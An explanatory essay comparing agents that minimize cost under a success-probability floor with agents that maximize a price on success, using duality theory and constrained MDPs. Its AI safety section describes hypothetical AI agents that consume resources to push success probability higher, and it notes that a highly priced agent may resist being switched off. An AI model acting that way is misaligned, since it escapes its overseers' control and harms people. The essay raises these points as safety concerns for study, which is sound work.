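# Minimizing cost under a success floor and maximizing success at a price: are they the same agent?

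## Two ways to ask an agent to succeed cheaply

In many tasks, an agent may fail to reach its goal, and trying has a cost. A robot carrying goods across a warehouse may not reach the loading dock, but it drains its battery either way. Taking more care makes it more likely to arrive but uses more charge. Its designer needs a way to specify how much care is enough.

A designer can tell an agent to reach a goal at low cost in two standard ways. The first is to set a success floor, a minimum probability that the agent's plan reaches the goal, and tell the agent to meet that floor at the least expected cost. The second is to put a price on success and tell the agent to maximize the price times the probability of success, minus the expected cost. We call the first kind of agent a floor-keeping agent and the second a priced agent.

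"Be 95 percent sure of getting there and don't waste anything" sounds like a limited errand, while "maximize" suggests an agent that never has enough. Yet Lagrangian duality, a standard piece of optimization theory, links each floor to a price within any one decision problem, so an agent that keeps to a floor may be an ordinary maximizer under another description.

### The two objectives

A plan, which the technical literature calls a policy, is a complete rule for acting. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, define it as a map from the states an agent may be in to the actions it takes there, and they allow the agent to choose an action at random. Because the world is uncertain, a plan determines only how probable each course of events is, which is why Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, call a policy a lottery, a term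 from expected utility theory.

Two numbers summarize the lottery. The success probability of a plan π, written P(π), is the probability that the agent reaches the goal. The expected cost, C(π), is the average cost over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. Authors differ over which costs to include in this average. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) considers one version that averages over successful attempts only and another that also includes costs incurred before failure. Here, C(π) includes all costs, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

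With p for the success floor, the floor-keeping agent solves this problem:

minimize C(π) subject to P(π) ≥ p.

With λ for the price of success, which the designer fixes in advance, the priced agent solves this one:

maximize λP(π) − C(π).

The price λ is in the same units as the cost C, such as battery charge or money. If λ is 100, guaranteed success is worth 100 of those units, and each extra percentage point of success probability is worth 1.

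Success floors have a long history in automated planning. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) proposed planners that look for a plan with a success probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user supplies ε. These planners do not minimize cost and accept any plan that meets the floor. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a floor with cost minimization. In its example, a warehouse vehicle must reach a loading dock without hitting any workers. The user sets the required probability of success, and the vehicle must find the way of driving that meets this requirement using the least battery charge. Such problems are common enough that PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, has a query type for them. According to its manual page *Multi-objective Properties*, a user can ask for the best achievable value of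 one quantity over all strategies that keep a given probability above or below a bound.

Planning research also uses the priced instruction, usually as a penalty for failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies sequential decision problems with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. One of its proposals is to charge a finite penalty D for ending up in a dead end. This is equivalent to rewarding success. The expected cost plus the expected penalty is C(π) + D(1 − P(π)), which equals D − (DP(π) − C(π)). Since D is constant, minimizing this total means maximizing DP(π) − C(π), with D in the role of λ. Under the proposal, the agent also gives up and takes the penalty as soon as the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, so the price on success also limits the cost the agent will accept to achieve it.

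A simpler alternative to both instructions is to make success as probable as possible and use cost only to break ties. Freire and Delgado test this rule on a person who wants to cross a river. The person can walk some distance upstream and then swim, with a 20 percent chance at each stroke of drifting toward a waterfall, or can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross safely. Walking farther before swimming reduces the danger, but only the bridge removes it, so a person following the rule always walks to the bridge. A success floor or a price can allow the person to swim instead. Freire and Delgado also prove that maximizing success first can require an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in success probability. Otsubo similarly objects that the rule is likely to produce plans that are too conservative.

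### The priced objective as an expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an expected-utility maximizer picks the plan with the highest average utility. The priced agent does this. Let an outcome's utility be λ if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, minus the cost incurred in either case. The first part averages to λ times the probability of success and the second to the expected cost, so the plan's expected utility is λP(π) − C(π).

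Freire and Delgado use a more general formula, in which the utility of an outcome is some function of its cost, plus a constant K if the agent reached the goal. The priced objective is the special case where K is λ and the function is minus the cost. They prefer a function that stays within fixed limits, with K larger than the distance between those limits, because then every success outranks every failure, whatever their costs. The priced agent does not have this property. At a price of 100, a success that costs 150 is worth −50 and a failure that costs nothing is worth 0, so the agent prefers the failure.

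The floor can't be rewritten this way, at least on its face. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, whereas the floor constrains the whole lottery over them. The robot either arrives or doesn't, and only its plan can have a success probability of 0.95. Some utility function might still lead to the same choices.

### Four plans

A small example makes the comparison concrete. Suppose the agent has four plans to choose from.

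| Plan | Success probability | Expected cost | Value at a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | 0.80 | 1 | 79 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 4 | 91 |
| Exhaustive | 0.99 | 10 | 89 |

If the floor-keeping agent has a success floor of 0.95, doing nothing and the basic plan fall short. The careful and exhaustive plans both qualify, and the agent chooses the careful plan because it is cheaper.

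The last column shows the priced agent's score, λP(π) − C(π), for each plan when the price λ is 100. The careful plan again scores highest, with 91. Averaging over outcomes gives the same figure. If the careful plan always costs 4, the agent ends up with 100 − 4 = 96 with probability 0.95 and −4 with probability 0.05, for an average of 91.2 − 0.2 = 91.

Both agents choose the careful plan, but for different reasons. The priced agent rejects the exhaustive plan because its extra four percentage points of success are worth 4 but add 6 to the cost. The floor-keeping agent gives no value to success above 0.95. Both plans clear that floor, so it chooses the careful plan because it costs 4 rather than 10.

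The two instructions also fail in different ways. None of the four plans meets a floor of 0.995, so that instruction selects no plan and the designer has to add a fallback. Pan and colleagues have the agent switch to raising the probability of success in any state where the threshold is out of reach. A priced agent always has a best plan, but its designer may not know in advance how reliable that plan will be. Otsubo makes this complaint about penalties for failure, since the size of the penalty has no clear relation to the resulting probability of failure. A designer who knows that the vehicle must be 95 percent reliable, but not what an arrival is worth in battery charge, will find the floor much easier to specify.

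### Why people concerned with AI safety want a floor

Goldman and Boddy had a practical reason for their floor. They granted that maximizing expected utility was ideally the right thing to do, but pointed out that nobody could turn a planner's goals into a utility function without human help, and that engineers of risky systems often think it infeasible or undesirable to write one down. Such engineers specify a bound on the probability of failure over some period of use. In AI safety, the reason for a floor is instead the worry that an agent with a perfectly clear utility function will pursue it too hard.

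Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, is an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility function is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the system can never be certain that it has succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of a pink car above a plan with a 0.999 probability. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky's general condition for disaster is that one more unit of energy always yields a slightly preferable prospect, which gives the agent reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

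Nate Soares makes the same point in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when it is 99.9 percent confident that the cauldron is full, a broom with resources to spare will keep fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares argues that maximizing the expectation of a limited goal makes the goal open-ended.

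Both stories concern an agent that counts only success. In the four-plan example, it would take the exhaustive plan, and then a still more thorough one if one were available. A priced agent with λ at 100 stops at the careful plan, because beyond that the added cost outweighs the gain. Putting a price on success therefore already weakens the pink-car example, provided that the cost covers what people care about, which is a serious proviso. Soares notes that Mickey's score leaves out a flooded workshop and the death of a bystander, and neither a priced agent nor a floor-keeping agent takes account of anything missing from C(π). The floor adds a stopping point that the designer can state directly as a probability.

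A floor by itself is not enough either. Arbital considers a rule that lets the agent carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This would permit mild behaviour, but it would also permit a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success and, in many cases, the plan of building a maximizer to do the job. Telling the agent to minimize cost gives it a reason to prefer the modest plan. A reader proposes this combination in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer*, Stuart Armstrong's post about agents that settle for good enough. The reader's agent would choose the solution with the least effort and harm to others from among those whose desirability exceeds a threshold. In the reader's examples, adjusting the curtains to light a room properly comes early in the ordering of solutions, while a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly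 never get to it.

But the agent again has something to push to an extreme, because it keeps trying to lower the cost even after success reaches the 0.95 floor. Yudkowsky raises this problem about AI systems that keep their side effects low, which might search through strange plans to reduce their measured impact in the twentieth decimal place.

### Three meanings of "maximizer"

Is an agent like that a maximizer? People use the word in at least three ways.

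On the weakest reading, a maximizer is anything that takes the top option of some ranking. Jobst Heitzig, who works on AI agents that do not maximize, uses "optimize" in about this sense in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, to mean aiming for a maximum or minimum of some given function, exactly or approximately. The floor-keeping agent qualifies, because if each plan that meets the floor is scored by its negative cost and every other plan is scored at minus infinity, the agent takes the plan with the highest score. But almost any agent with a definite rule of choice also qualifies, since one can always write down a ranking with the chosen option on top.

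A stronger reading requires that, within one decision problem, the agent's chosen plan maximize the expected value of some utility function over outcomes that rewards success and penalizes cost. If a fifth plan always cost 4, as the careful plan does, but succeeded only 80 percent of the time, no such function could explain choosing it, because the careful plan succeeds more often for the same money. The floor-keeping agent meets this requirement in the four-plan example, because maximizing expected utility at a price of 100 also selects the careful plan. Duality can be used to find out how far this extends to other problems.

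On the most demanding reading, the agent maximizes the expected value of the same utility function in every task, so an observer who worked out λ from its conduct in one warehouse could predict what it will do in the next. The best-known arguments about advanced AI depend on something like this. In *AI Alignment*, an earlier MIRI talk, Yudkowsky holds that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had coherent probabilities and consistent utility functions. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out the argument that we should expect such systems to act as if they maximized expected utility. If the function could change with every new task, we could predict very little from the claim.

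The SatisfIA project sets out to build agents that are not maximizers. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes how it gives them goals in the form of constraints, or "aspirations", instead of a function to maximize. A success floor is also a constraint, but the project's next post, *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, has the agent aim at an exact expected total. It contrasts this with asking for "at least" that much, which would still allow the agent to maximize the total. A cost term weakens that objection whenever extra success costs extra, but it does so by giving the agent a quantity to minimize, which is optimization by Heitzig's definition.

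Much of the dispute over floor-keeping agents therefore comes from people using "maximizer" in different senses. One person may be right to call the agent a maximizer because some price reproduces its choice in the problem at hand, and another may also be right to refuse the word because they doubt that the same price would work in the next problem.

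## How a success floor turns into a price

In the four-plan example, the agent chose the careful plan under both a floor of 0.95 and a price of 100. Such a match exists in general, but it is much easier to prove in one direction. A few lines of algebra show that any plan an agent picks at a given price is also optimal under some floor. Going from a floor to a price requires letting the agent choose between plans at random.

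### From a price to a floor

Suppose that the plan π* maximizes λP(π) − C(π) at some price λ ≥ 0, and take any other plan π that succeeds at least as often. Because π* has the highest score,

λP(π) − C(π) ≤ λP(π*) − C(π*).

Rearranging gives

C(π) − C(π*) ≥ λ(P(π) − P(π*)) ≥ 0.

So π costs at least as much as π*. Since this holds for every plan that succeeds at least as often as π*, a floor-keeping agent with its floor at P(π*) could also choose π*.

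Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, made this argument for the problem of dividing limited resources among activities. A Lagrange multiplier is a price on a constraint, and people had mostly used such prices with smooth functions and calculus. Everett pointed out that the method allows any functions over any set of options. The algebra above, for example, works equally well for four plans or infinitely many. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, though it may not find one for every problem.

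The four plans show how the search for a matching price can fail. Ties aside, a priced agent will choose a plan with a success probability of 0, 0.80, 0.95 or 0.99, whatever the price. If a designer wants a floor of 0.97, no price will produce a plan that meets it exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, observed that many practical problems have this defect, although some price may still produce a plan close enough to be useful.

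### Mixing and the cost frontier

An agent that may choose at random can fill the gaps. Suppose it follows plan π₁ with probability μ and plan π₂ otherwise. Its overall success probability is then μP(π₁) + (1 − μ)P(π₂), and its expected cost is the same weighted average of the two costs. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the careful and exhaustive plans, it succeeds with probability 0.97 at an expected cost of 7. Without the coin, it would have to pay 10 for the exhaustive plan to meet a floor of 0.97. (The floor applies before the toss. Half the time, the agent goes on to follow a plan that succeeds only 95 percent of the time.)

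Let c(p) be the least expected cost of meeting the floor p, with mixes allowed. The graph of c is the cost frontier. c(p) never falls as p rises, because raising the floor can only rule plans out.

Mixing also makes the frontier convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never runs below it. To see why, take two floors p₁ and p₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the cheapest plans that meet them. An agent that mixes these plans with weights μ and 1 − μ succeeds with probability at least μp₁ + (1 − μ)p₂ and pays μc(p₁) + (1 − μ)c(p₂) on average. The cheapest plan for that in-between floor can't cost more than this mix, so

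c(μp₁ + (1 − μ)p₂) ≤ μc(p₁) + (1 − μ)c(p₂).

The right-hand side is the height of the straight line, and the left-hand side is the height of the curve.

### From a floor to a price

At any point in the interior of a convex curve, one can draw a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Mathematicians call it a supporting line. Let λ be its slope at the floor p. Then for every success probability q that the agent can reach,

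c(q) ≥ c(p) + λ(q − p).

The slope is not negative, because the frontier never falls.

Now let π* be a plan that the floor-keeping agent might choose, so that C(π*) = c(p) and P(π*) ≥ p. Any plan π costs at least c(P(π)), since c gives the least cost for that level of success. Putting P(π) in place of q, we get C(π) ≥ c(p) + λ(P(π) − p), or

λP(π) − C(π) ≤ λp − c(p) ≤ λP(π*) − C(π*).

No plan scores higher than π* at the price λ, so a priced agent could also choose π*. The slope λ is the shadow price of the floor, the extra expected cost per unit of extra success probability.

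In the four-plan example, the frontier consists of three straight pieces, each made up of mixes of the plans at its ends.

| Piece of the frontier | Extra success probability | Extra cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing to basic | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Basic to careful | 0.15 | 3 | 20 |
| Careful to exhaustive | 0.04 | 6 | 150 |

The slopes rise from one piece to the next because the curve is convex. They are also the prices at which the priced agent switches plans. It does nothing below 1.25, takes the basic plan between 1.25 and 20, the careful plan between 20 and 150, and the exhaustive plan above 150.

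A floor of 0.95 falls on a corner, where many supporting lines fit, so any price from 20 to 150 matches it, including the 100 used in the earlier comparison. The low end of the range gives the saving from lowering the floor, which is 0.2 for one percentage point, and the high end gives the added cost of raising it, which is 1.5 for one point.

A floor of 0.97 falls halfway along the steepest piece, and only a price of 150 matches this floor. At that price, the careful plan scores 142.5 − 4 = 138.5, the exhaustive plan scores 148.5 − 10 = 138.5, and an even mix of the two scores 145.5 − 7 = 138.5.

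### What a wrong price still tells the designer

A designer who guesses the price wrongly still learns something about the cost of the floor. Suppose the agent may miss the floor but pays λ for each unit of success probability it falls short by, and gets λ back for each unit it has to spare. The least total it can achieve is

d(λ) = min over all π of [C(π) + λ(p − P(π))].

This is the dual function, d(λ). It equals λp minus the priced agent's best score, so solving the priced problem also gives its value. For a plan that meets the floor, the charge is zero or negative, so the plan's total is at most its cost. Every price λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a lower bound, d(λ) ≤ c(p), on the minimum cost of meeting the floor.

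For a floor of 0.97, three prices give these bounds:

| Price | Best plans at that price | Best score | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Careful | 91 | 97 − 91 = 6 |
| 150 | Careful, exhaustive and their mixes | 138.5 | 145.5 − 138.5 = 7 |
| 200 | Exhaustive | 188 | 194 − 188 = 6 |

At a price of 100, the agent falls short of the floor and pays the charge, because more success would cost it more than the charge. At a price of 200, it exceeds the floor and collects payment for the excess. The bound is highest at a price of 150, where it equals 7, the cost of the even mix. No plan that meets the floor can cost less than the bound, so the even mix is the cheapest such plan.

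The duality gap is the true least cost minus the highest of these bounds, and here it is zero. The gap would be 3 for an agent that isn't allowed to mix plans, because its least cost is 10. Banning mixes doesn't change the bounds, since a mix never scores higher than the best plan in it.

The dual function d(λ) is the lowest of a set of straight lines, one for each plan, so it has a single peak, which may be flat. At a floor of 0.95, for example, it equals 4 at every price from 20 to 150. A search for the right price can therefore keep increasing d(λ) without getting stuck on a lower peak.

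Brooks and Geoffrion worked out how to find the price when there are too many plans to list. The designer starts with a few plans, finds the cheapest mix of them that meets the floor, and reads off the price. The designer then finds which of all the available plans a priced agent would pick at that price. If that plan beats the ones already in hand, the designer adds it and repeats the calculation.

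Suppose the designer has a floor of 0.97 and begins with only the do-nothing and exhaustive plans. The cheapest mix costs about 9.80, at a price of about 10.1. The basic plan scores highest at that price, so the designer adds it. The cheapest mix now costs about 9.05, and the careful plan scores highest at the new price of about 47.4. Adding the careful plan lowers the cost to 7 and raises the price to 150. No plan scores higher at that price than those already included, so the search ends. Brooks and Geoffrion show that, with finitely many plans, the procedure always ends, and it amounts to the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs (problems in which both the objective and the constraints are linear).

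### Floors that cost nothing and floors that no plan can beat

Some floors make no difference. Suppose the do-nothing plan is unavailable, so the basic plan is the robot's cheapest option, and the floor is 0.70. The robot chooses the basic plan, as it would without a floor, and the plan's success rate exceeds the floor by ten percentage points. The frontier is flat at that point, so the shadow price is zero.

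By complementary slackness, λ(P(π*) − p) = 0, so either the plan meets the floor exactly or the price is zero. This follows from the supporting line. The plan π* reaches success probability P(π*) at cost c(p), so the frontier at P(π*) is at most c(p). But the line puts the frontier there at c(p) + λ(P(π*) − p) or more, so the added term can't be positive. Neither of its factors is negative, so it must be zero. Everett's original condition required the solution to use up each limited resource exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion relaxed it to require an exact match only where the price is positive.

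At the other extreme, the price can run away. The supporting-line argument covered floors in the interior of the frontier, where some plan succeeds more often than the floor requires. Such a plan puts a ceiling on the price. If a plan π̂ has P(π̂) > p, the supporting line gives

λ ≤ (C(π̂) − c(p)) / (P(π̂) − p).

If the floor is 0.97, the exhaustive plan exceeds it by 0.02 and costs 3 more than the mix, so the price is at most 3/0.02 = 150.

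Optimization theorists call the existence of such a plan Slater's condition. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call it strict feasibility and assume it in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), where they limit the probability that an agent's total cost gets too high.

When no plan beats the floor, there may be no finite price that makes the agent meet it. With infinitely many plans to choose from, the frontier can become steeper without limit as it nears the highest success probability the agent can reach. The agent then ends up slightly below that maximum at every finite price. The duality gap is still zero because the dual function approaches the true least cost as the price grows, but it doesn't reach that cost at any finite price.

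### Plans that unfold step by step

Real plans usually involve a series of choices rather than one choice from a list. The warehouse robot, for example, decides again at every junction. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on expected totals, such as a success floor.

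Convexity is harder to see here. Suppose the robot must press two switches in turn to open the loading dock. One plan is to press both, and another is to press neither. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose a plan, it opens the dock half the time. If it averages the plans step by step, pressing each switch with probability one half, it opens the dock only a quarter of the time. Success is therefore not a linear function of the action probabilities, and the constrained problem is not convex when written in terms of them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines whether this lack of convexity creates a duality gap and finds that it does not.

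The remedy is to describe a plan by how often it does things. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends. Write k(s,a) for the cost of that step, b(s) for the probability that the run begins in s, and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that the step leads to s′. The floor-keeping agent's problem becomes:

minimize Σ x(s,a)k(s,a)

subject to

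- Σₐ x(s,a) = b(s) + Σ x(s′,a′)T(s|s′,a′), for every state s in which the run continues,
- Σ x(s,a)T(goal|s,a) ≥ p,
- x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often, on average, as it enters. The second is the success floor. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the expected number of arrivals there is the probability of success. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a linear program.

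Any solution x also gives a plan that, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total for that state. This plan has the same frequencies as x. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, which draws on Eitan Altman's standard book about these problems, proves the corresponding result for discounted problems, where later steps count for less. In the switch example, averaging the frequencies of the two plans gives a robot that presses the first switch half the time and, after pressing it, always presses the second. It opens the dock half the time, as the coin toss did.

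Averages of frequencies therefore correspond to real plans, so the convexity proof holds. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every plan ends the run after a finite expected number of steps, the frontier has finitely many straight pieces. Its last piece has a finite slope, so even the highest floor the agent can meet has a finite price, and Slater's condition is unnecessary. In the four-plan example, any price of 150 or more corresponds to a floor of 0.99.

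*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to problems with a continuum of states and actions. It covers discounted totals and assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition. As before, the proof averages frequencies to show that the best achievable value is a concave function of the limits, then uses a classical theorem to conclude that the gap is zero. An agent that stores its plan in a neural network can't represent every plan exactly, but the paper shows that a good enough network makes the resulting loss as small as one likes.

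A success floor usually involves undiscounted totals, because a late arrival counts as much as an early one. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, covers such totals and finds no duality gap under suitable conditions. The agent in *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) is the closest to one that keeps a success floor. It minimizes expected cost while keeping the probability of hitting a forbidden state before the target below a limit. If every run ends at either the target or a forbidden state, a 5 percent limit on failure is the same as a 95 percent floor on success. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that there is no duality gap as long as some plan meets the limit, with a separate multiplier for each possible starting state.

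The random choice that all this relies on can be limited to a single state. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a finite problem with n constraints always has a best plan that randomizes in at most n states, and a success floor is one constraint. Yao, Wang and Shroff (2023), in *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints*, find this pattern in a wireless device that must keep a remote monitor up to date on limited energy. The best plan mixes two deterministic plans that differ in at most one state and are both optimal at the same price on energy.

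Garde, Champati and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Minimizing Age of Detection for a Markov Source over a Lossy Channel*, calculate such a mix. Their monitor may request a sensor reading in at most a tenth of time slots on average, and they find a price of 0.3 per request. They then solve the problem at prices of 0.2999 and 0.3001 and combine the two resulting plans with a randomization factor of 0.428 to meet the limit.

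The result depends on the agent knowing the probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that judge each plan by the worst case within a range of possible models. It gives an example with a positive duality gap, which shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single model. The worst case can differ from plan to plan, so the cost and success probability of a mix of plans need not be averages of those of its parts.

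### The exact result

If every run of a finite constrained Markov decision process ends, the agent may mix plans, and some plan meets the floor p, then there is a price λ ≥ 0 at which every plan the floor-keeping agent might choose maximizes λP(π) − C(π).

"Among" matters because other plans may tie with it, including plans that miss the floor. For example, at a price of 150, the careful plan scores as well as the even mix but succeeds only 95 percent of the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving the priced problem at the right price guarantees a plan that solves the constrained problem.

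The problem and the floor also have to be fixed before the price, because the price depends on both. If the exhaustive plan cost 20 instead of 10, the even mix would still meet a floor of 0.97, but the corresponding price would rise from 150 to 400.

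## How the price rises as the floor approaches certainty

In the four-plan example, the price of success rises from 1.25 to 20 to 150 as the floor rises, but only because of the numbers chosen for the table. In general, how fast the price climbs near certainty depends on how the agent increases its reliability. A few methods are simple enough to work out exactly, and the price climbs at very different rates among them.

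### Paying for attempts in advance

An agent sends identical parcels to the loading dock and succeeds if at least one arrives. Each parcel costs 1 and has a 50% chance of arriving, independently of the others. The agent sends all the parcels at once, so it pays for every one before learning whether any arrived.

With n parcels, the probability that none arrives is (1/2)ⁿ. The agent meets a floor of p exactly when this equals 1 − p, which takes n = log₂(1/(1 − p)) parcels. If we treat parcels as divisible, this number is also the least cost c(p), and the slope of the frontier is

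λ = 1/((1 − p) ln 2) ≈ 1.44/(1 − p).

| Floor | Total cost | Price of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 144 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1,443 |
| 0.999999 | 20 | 1.44 million |

Each extra parcel halves the chance of failure. When that chance is 10 percent, a parcel adds 5 percentage points of success. When it is 0.1 percent, a parcel adds only 0.05 points, so each point costs a hundred times as much. Adding a nine to the floor, such as raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent, multiplies the price per point by ten but requires only 3.3 more parcels.

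Parcels can't be divided, but an agent that can mix plans gets nearly the same result. To meet a floor of 0.9, it mixes a three-parcel plan with a four-parcel plan, at a price of 16. The price rises to 128 at a floor of 0.99 and 1,024 at 0.999. More reliable parcels change only the constant. If each arrives with probability 0.9, the price is about 0.43/(1 − p).

At a floor of 0.999, the price is 1,443, though the agent spends only 10. The price is the cost per whole unit of probability, and only a thousandth of a unit remains. In this example, the price times the remaining chance of failure is 1.44 at every floor. The total cost is the area under the price curve, which can be small if the price rises sharply only as the floor nears certainty.

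The high price still matters for a priced agent. An agent that values success at 1,443 would pay for ten parcels here, but if it had no cheaper option, it would pay up to 1,443 for certain success. It may also have more reason to resist being switched off.

### Safety margins

Other agents become more reliable by adding a safety margin. For example, the robot might have to strengthen a ramp before it knows how heavy the load will be. Each unit of strength costs 1, and the ramp holds if its strength is at least the weight of the load.

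If the load follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the ramp can already carry the average load, then a floor of p requires a margin of zσ. Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p. Differentiating the cost zσ with respect to p gives

λ = σ/φ(z),

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z. The bell curve gets lower as the margin grows, so each further unit of strength guards against rarer loads. The price rises almost as fast as it does for parcels, while the margin itself barely grows.

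The total cost rises much faster if extreme loads are more common. In a heavy-tailed example, the probability that the load exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, and the robot builds the ramp from nothing. Doubling the ramp's strength then cuts the chance of failure to a quarter. A floor of p requires a strength of 1/√(1 − p), and for floors above two thirds, where mixing doesn't help, the price is

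λ = 1/(2(1 − p)^1.5).

At the other extreme, the load may have an upper limit. Suppose it is never more than 1, and exceeds any x below 1 with probability (1 − x)². The cost is then 1 − √(1 − p), and the price is 1/(2√(1 − p)).

| Load | Cost at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 | Price at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in units of σ | 1.3, 2.3, 3.1 | 5.7, 37.5, 297 |
| Heavy-tailed | 3.2, 10, 32 | 16, 500, 15,800 |
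| Limited to 1 | 0.68, 0.90, 0.97 | 1.6, 5, 16 |

With the limited load, a ramp of strength 1 never fails and costs only 1, but a priced agent won't build it at any finite price. At price λ, the agent builds a ramp of strength 1 − 1/(2λ), because the last bit of strength adds almost nothing to the probability of success.

A designer could instead penalize the agent according to the size of the shortfall. Branda's *Reformulation of General Chance Constrained Problems Using the Penalty Functions* proves that a large enough penalty of this kind can secure any required reliability. The proof assumes that some available decision never falls short, and Branda notes that this makes the approach less suitable for loads with no upper limit. The ramp is an easy case. If the robot is penalized N for each unit of weight that the ramp can't bear, it adds strength until the chance of failure is 1/N, whether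 the load is normal or heavy-tailed. A designer who wants a floor of 0.999 can therefore set N at 1,000 for either kind of load.

### Trying again only after a failure

The price doesn't have to rise at all. Let the parcel agent wait to see whether each parcel arrives and send another only if it doesn't. With a limit of n parcels, the agent still succeeds with probability p = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. But it always pays for the first parcel, pays for the second half the time, for the third a quarter of the time, and so on. Its expected cost is

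1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2p.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of meeting a floor p is p/q, so the price is 1/q at every floor, or 2 in the parcel example. A floor of 0.999 now costs about 2 parcels on average instead of 10. The tenth parcel adds very little success, but the agent needs it in only one of 512 runs, so its expected cost is proportionally small.

A constant price gives the designer very little control. A priced agent sends nothing if the price is below 2, and keeps sending parcels until one arrives if the price is above 2. At exactly 2, it is indifferent between all limits on the number of parcels. A floor of 0.99, by contrast, sets a specific level of reliability, and a floor-keeping agent can give up once it has met that level.

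This saving depends on the agent being able to recognize success. The enchanted broom in Soares's talk is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. An agent in that position can't use success as a signal to stop, so it faces something closer to the rising price of parcels sent in advance. The agent must also survive its failures, because a robot wrecked by a fall down a staircase can't try again.

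### A large enough penalty for each problem

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, studies staircases of this sort, with a finite penalty for a dead end playing the role of λ. Its example is a trip to a concert in another city. A business jet would almost guarantee arriving on time, while a regular flight with a layover is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so a sensible traveller takes the regular flight.

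For an ascent of Mount Everest, they treat the penalty for a fatal accident as infinite. But if every plan carries some risk of death, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so the penalty doesn't help choose between them. They therefore use the rule that maximizes the probability of success first and breaks ties by the expected cost of successful runs.

Kolobov and colleagues show that each problem has a finite threshold above which a finite penalty selects the same plans as the success-first rule. This agrees with the earlier result that the last piece of the frontier has a finite slope when a model has finitely many states and actions, as theirs do. In the four-plan example, the threshold is 150.

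They also show what can happen at or below the threshold. One action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, both have a total expected cost of 3, so a planner may return either one. The costs tie because the second action costs 2 more and adds 0.5 to the success probability, so the slope between them is 4, the same as the penalty.

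Kolobov and colleagues tested large penalties on 21 problems from two planning competitions, most of them with unavoidable dead ends. They inspected each problem and tried to guess a suitable penalty. A penalty of 500 produced a plan that was optimal under both approaches in all 21 problems, and solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, but only when the planner used shortcuts for spotting dead ends. Without them, it took orders of magnitude longer.

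These results show that a price of 500 was enough for a set of competition puzzles, but for parcels sent in advance it gives a success probability of only about 0.997, which is too low for a demanding floor. Kolobov and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they find it easy to guess by inspecting the problem.

To compare two plans, Freire and Delgado divide the expected cost of the more reliable plan by its advantage in success probability. Any penalty larger than the result makes the agent prefer the more reliable plan. If every run of the exhaustive plan costs 10, comparing it with the careful plan gives 10/0.04 = 250. The true threshold is 150, because the formula ignores the careful plan's cost of 4.

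If there are finitely many plans, the designer can compute this figure for each pair and use the largest. With infinitely many plans, there may be no largest figure. In the parcel example, no penalty makes the agent maximize its chance of success, because one more parcel always raises that chance.

### No single penalty for every problem

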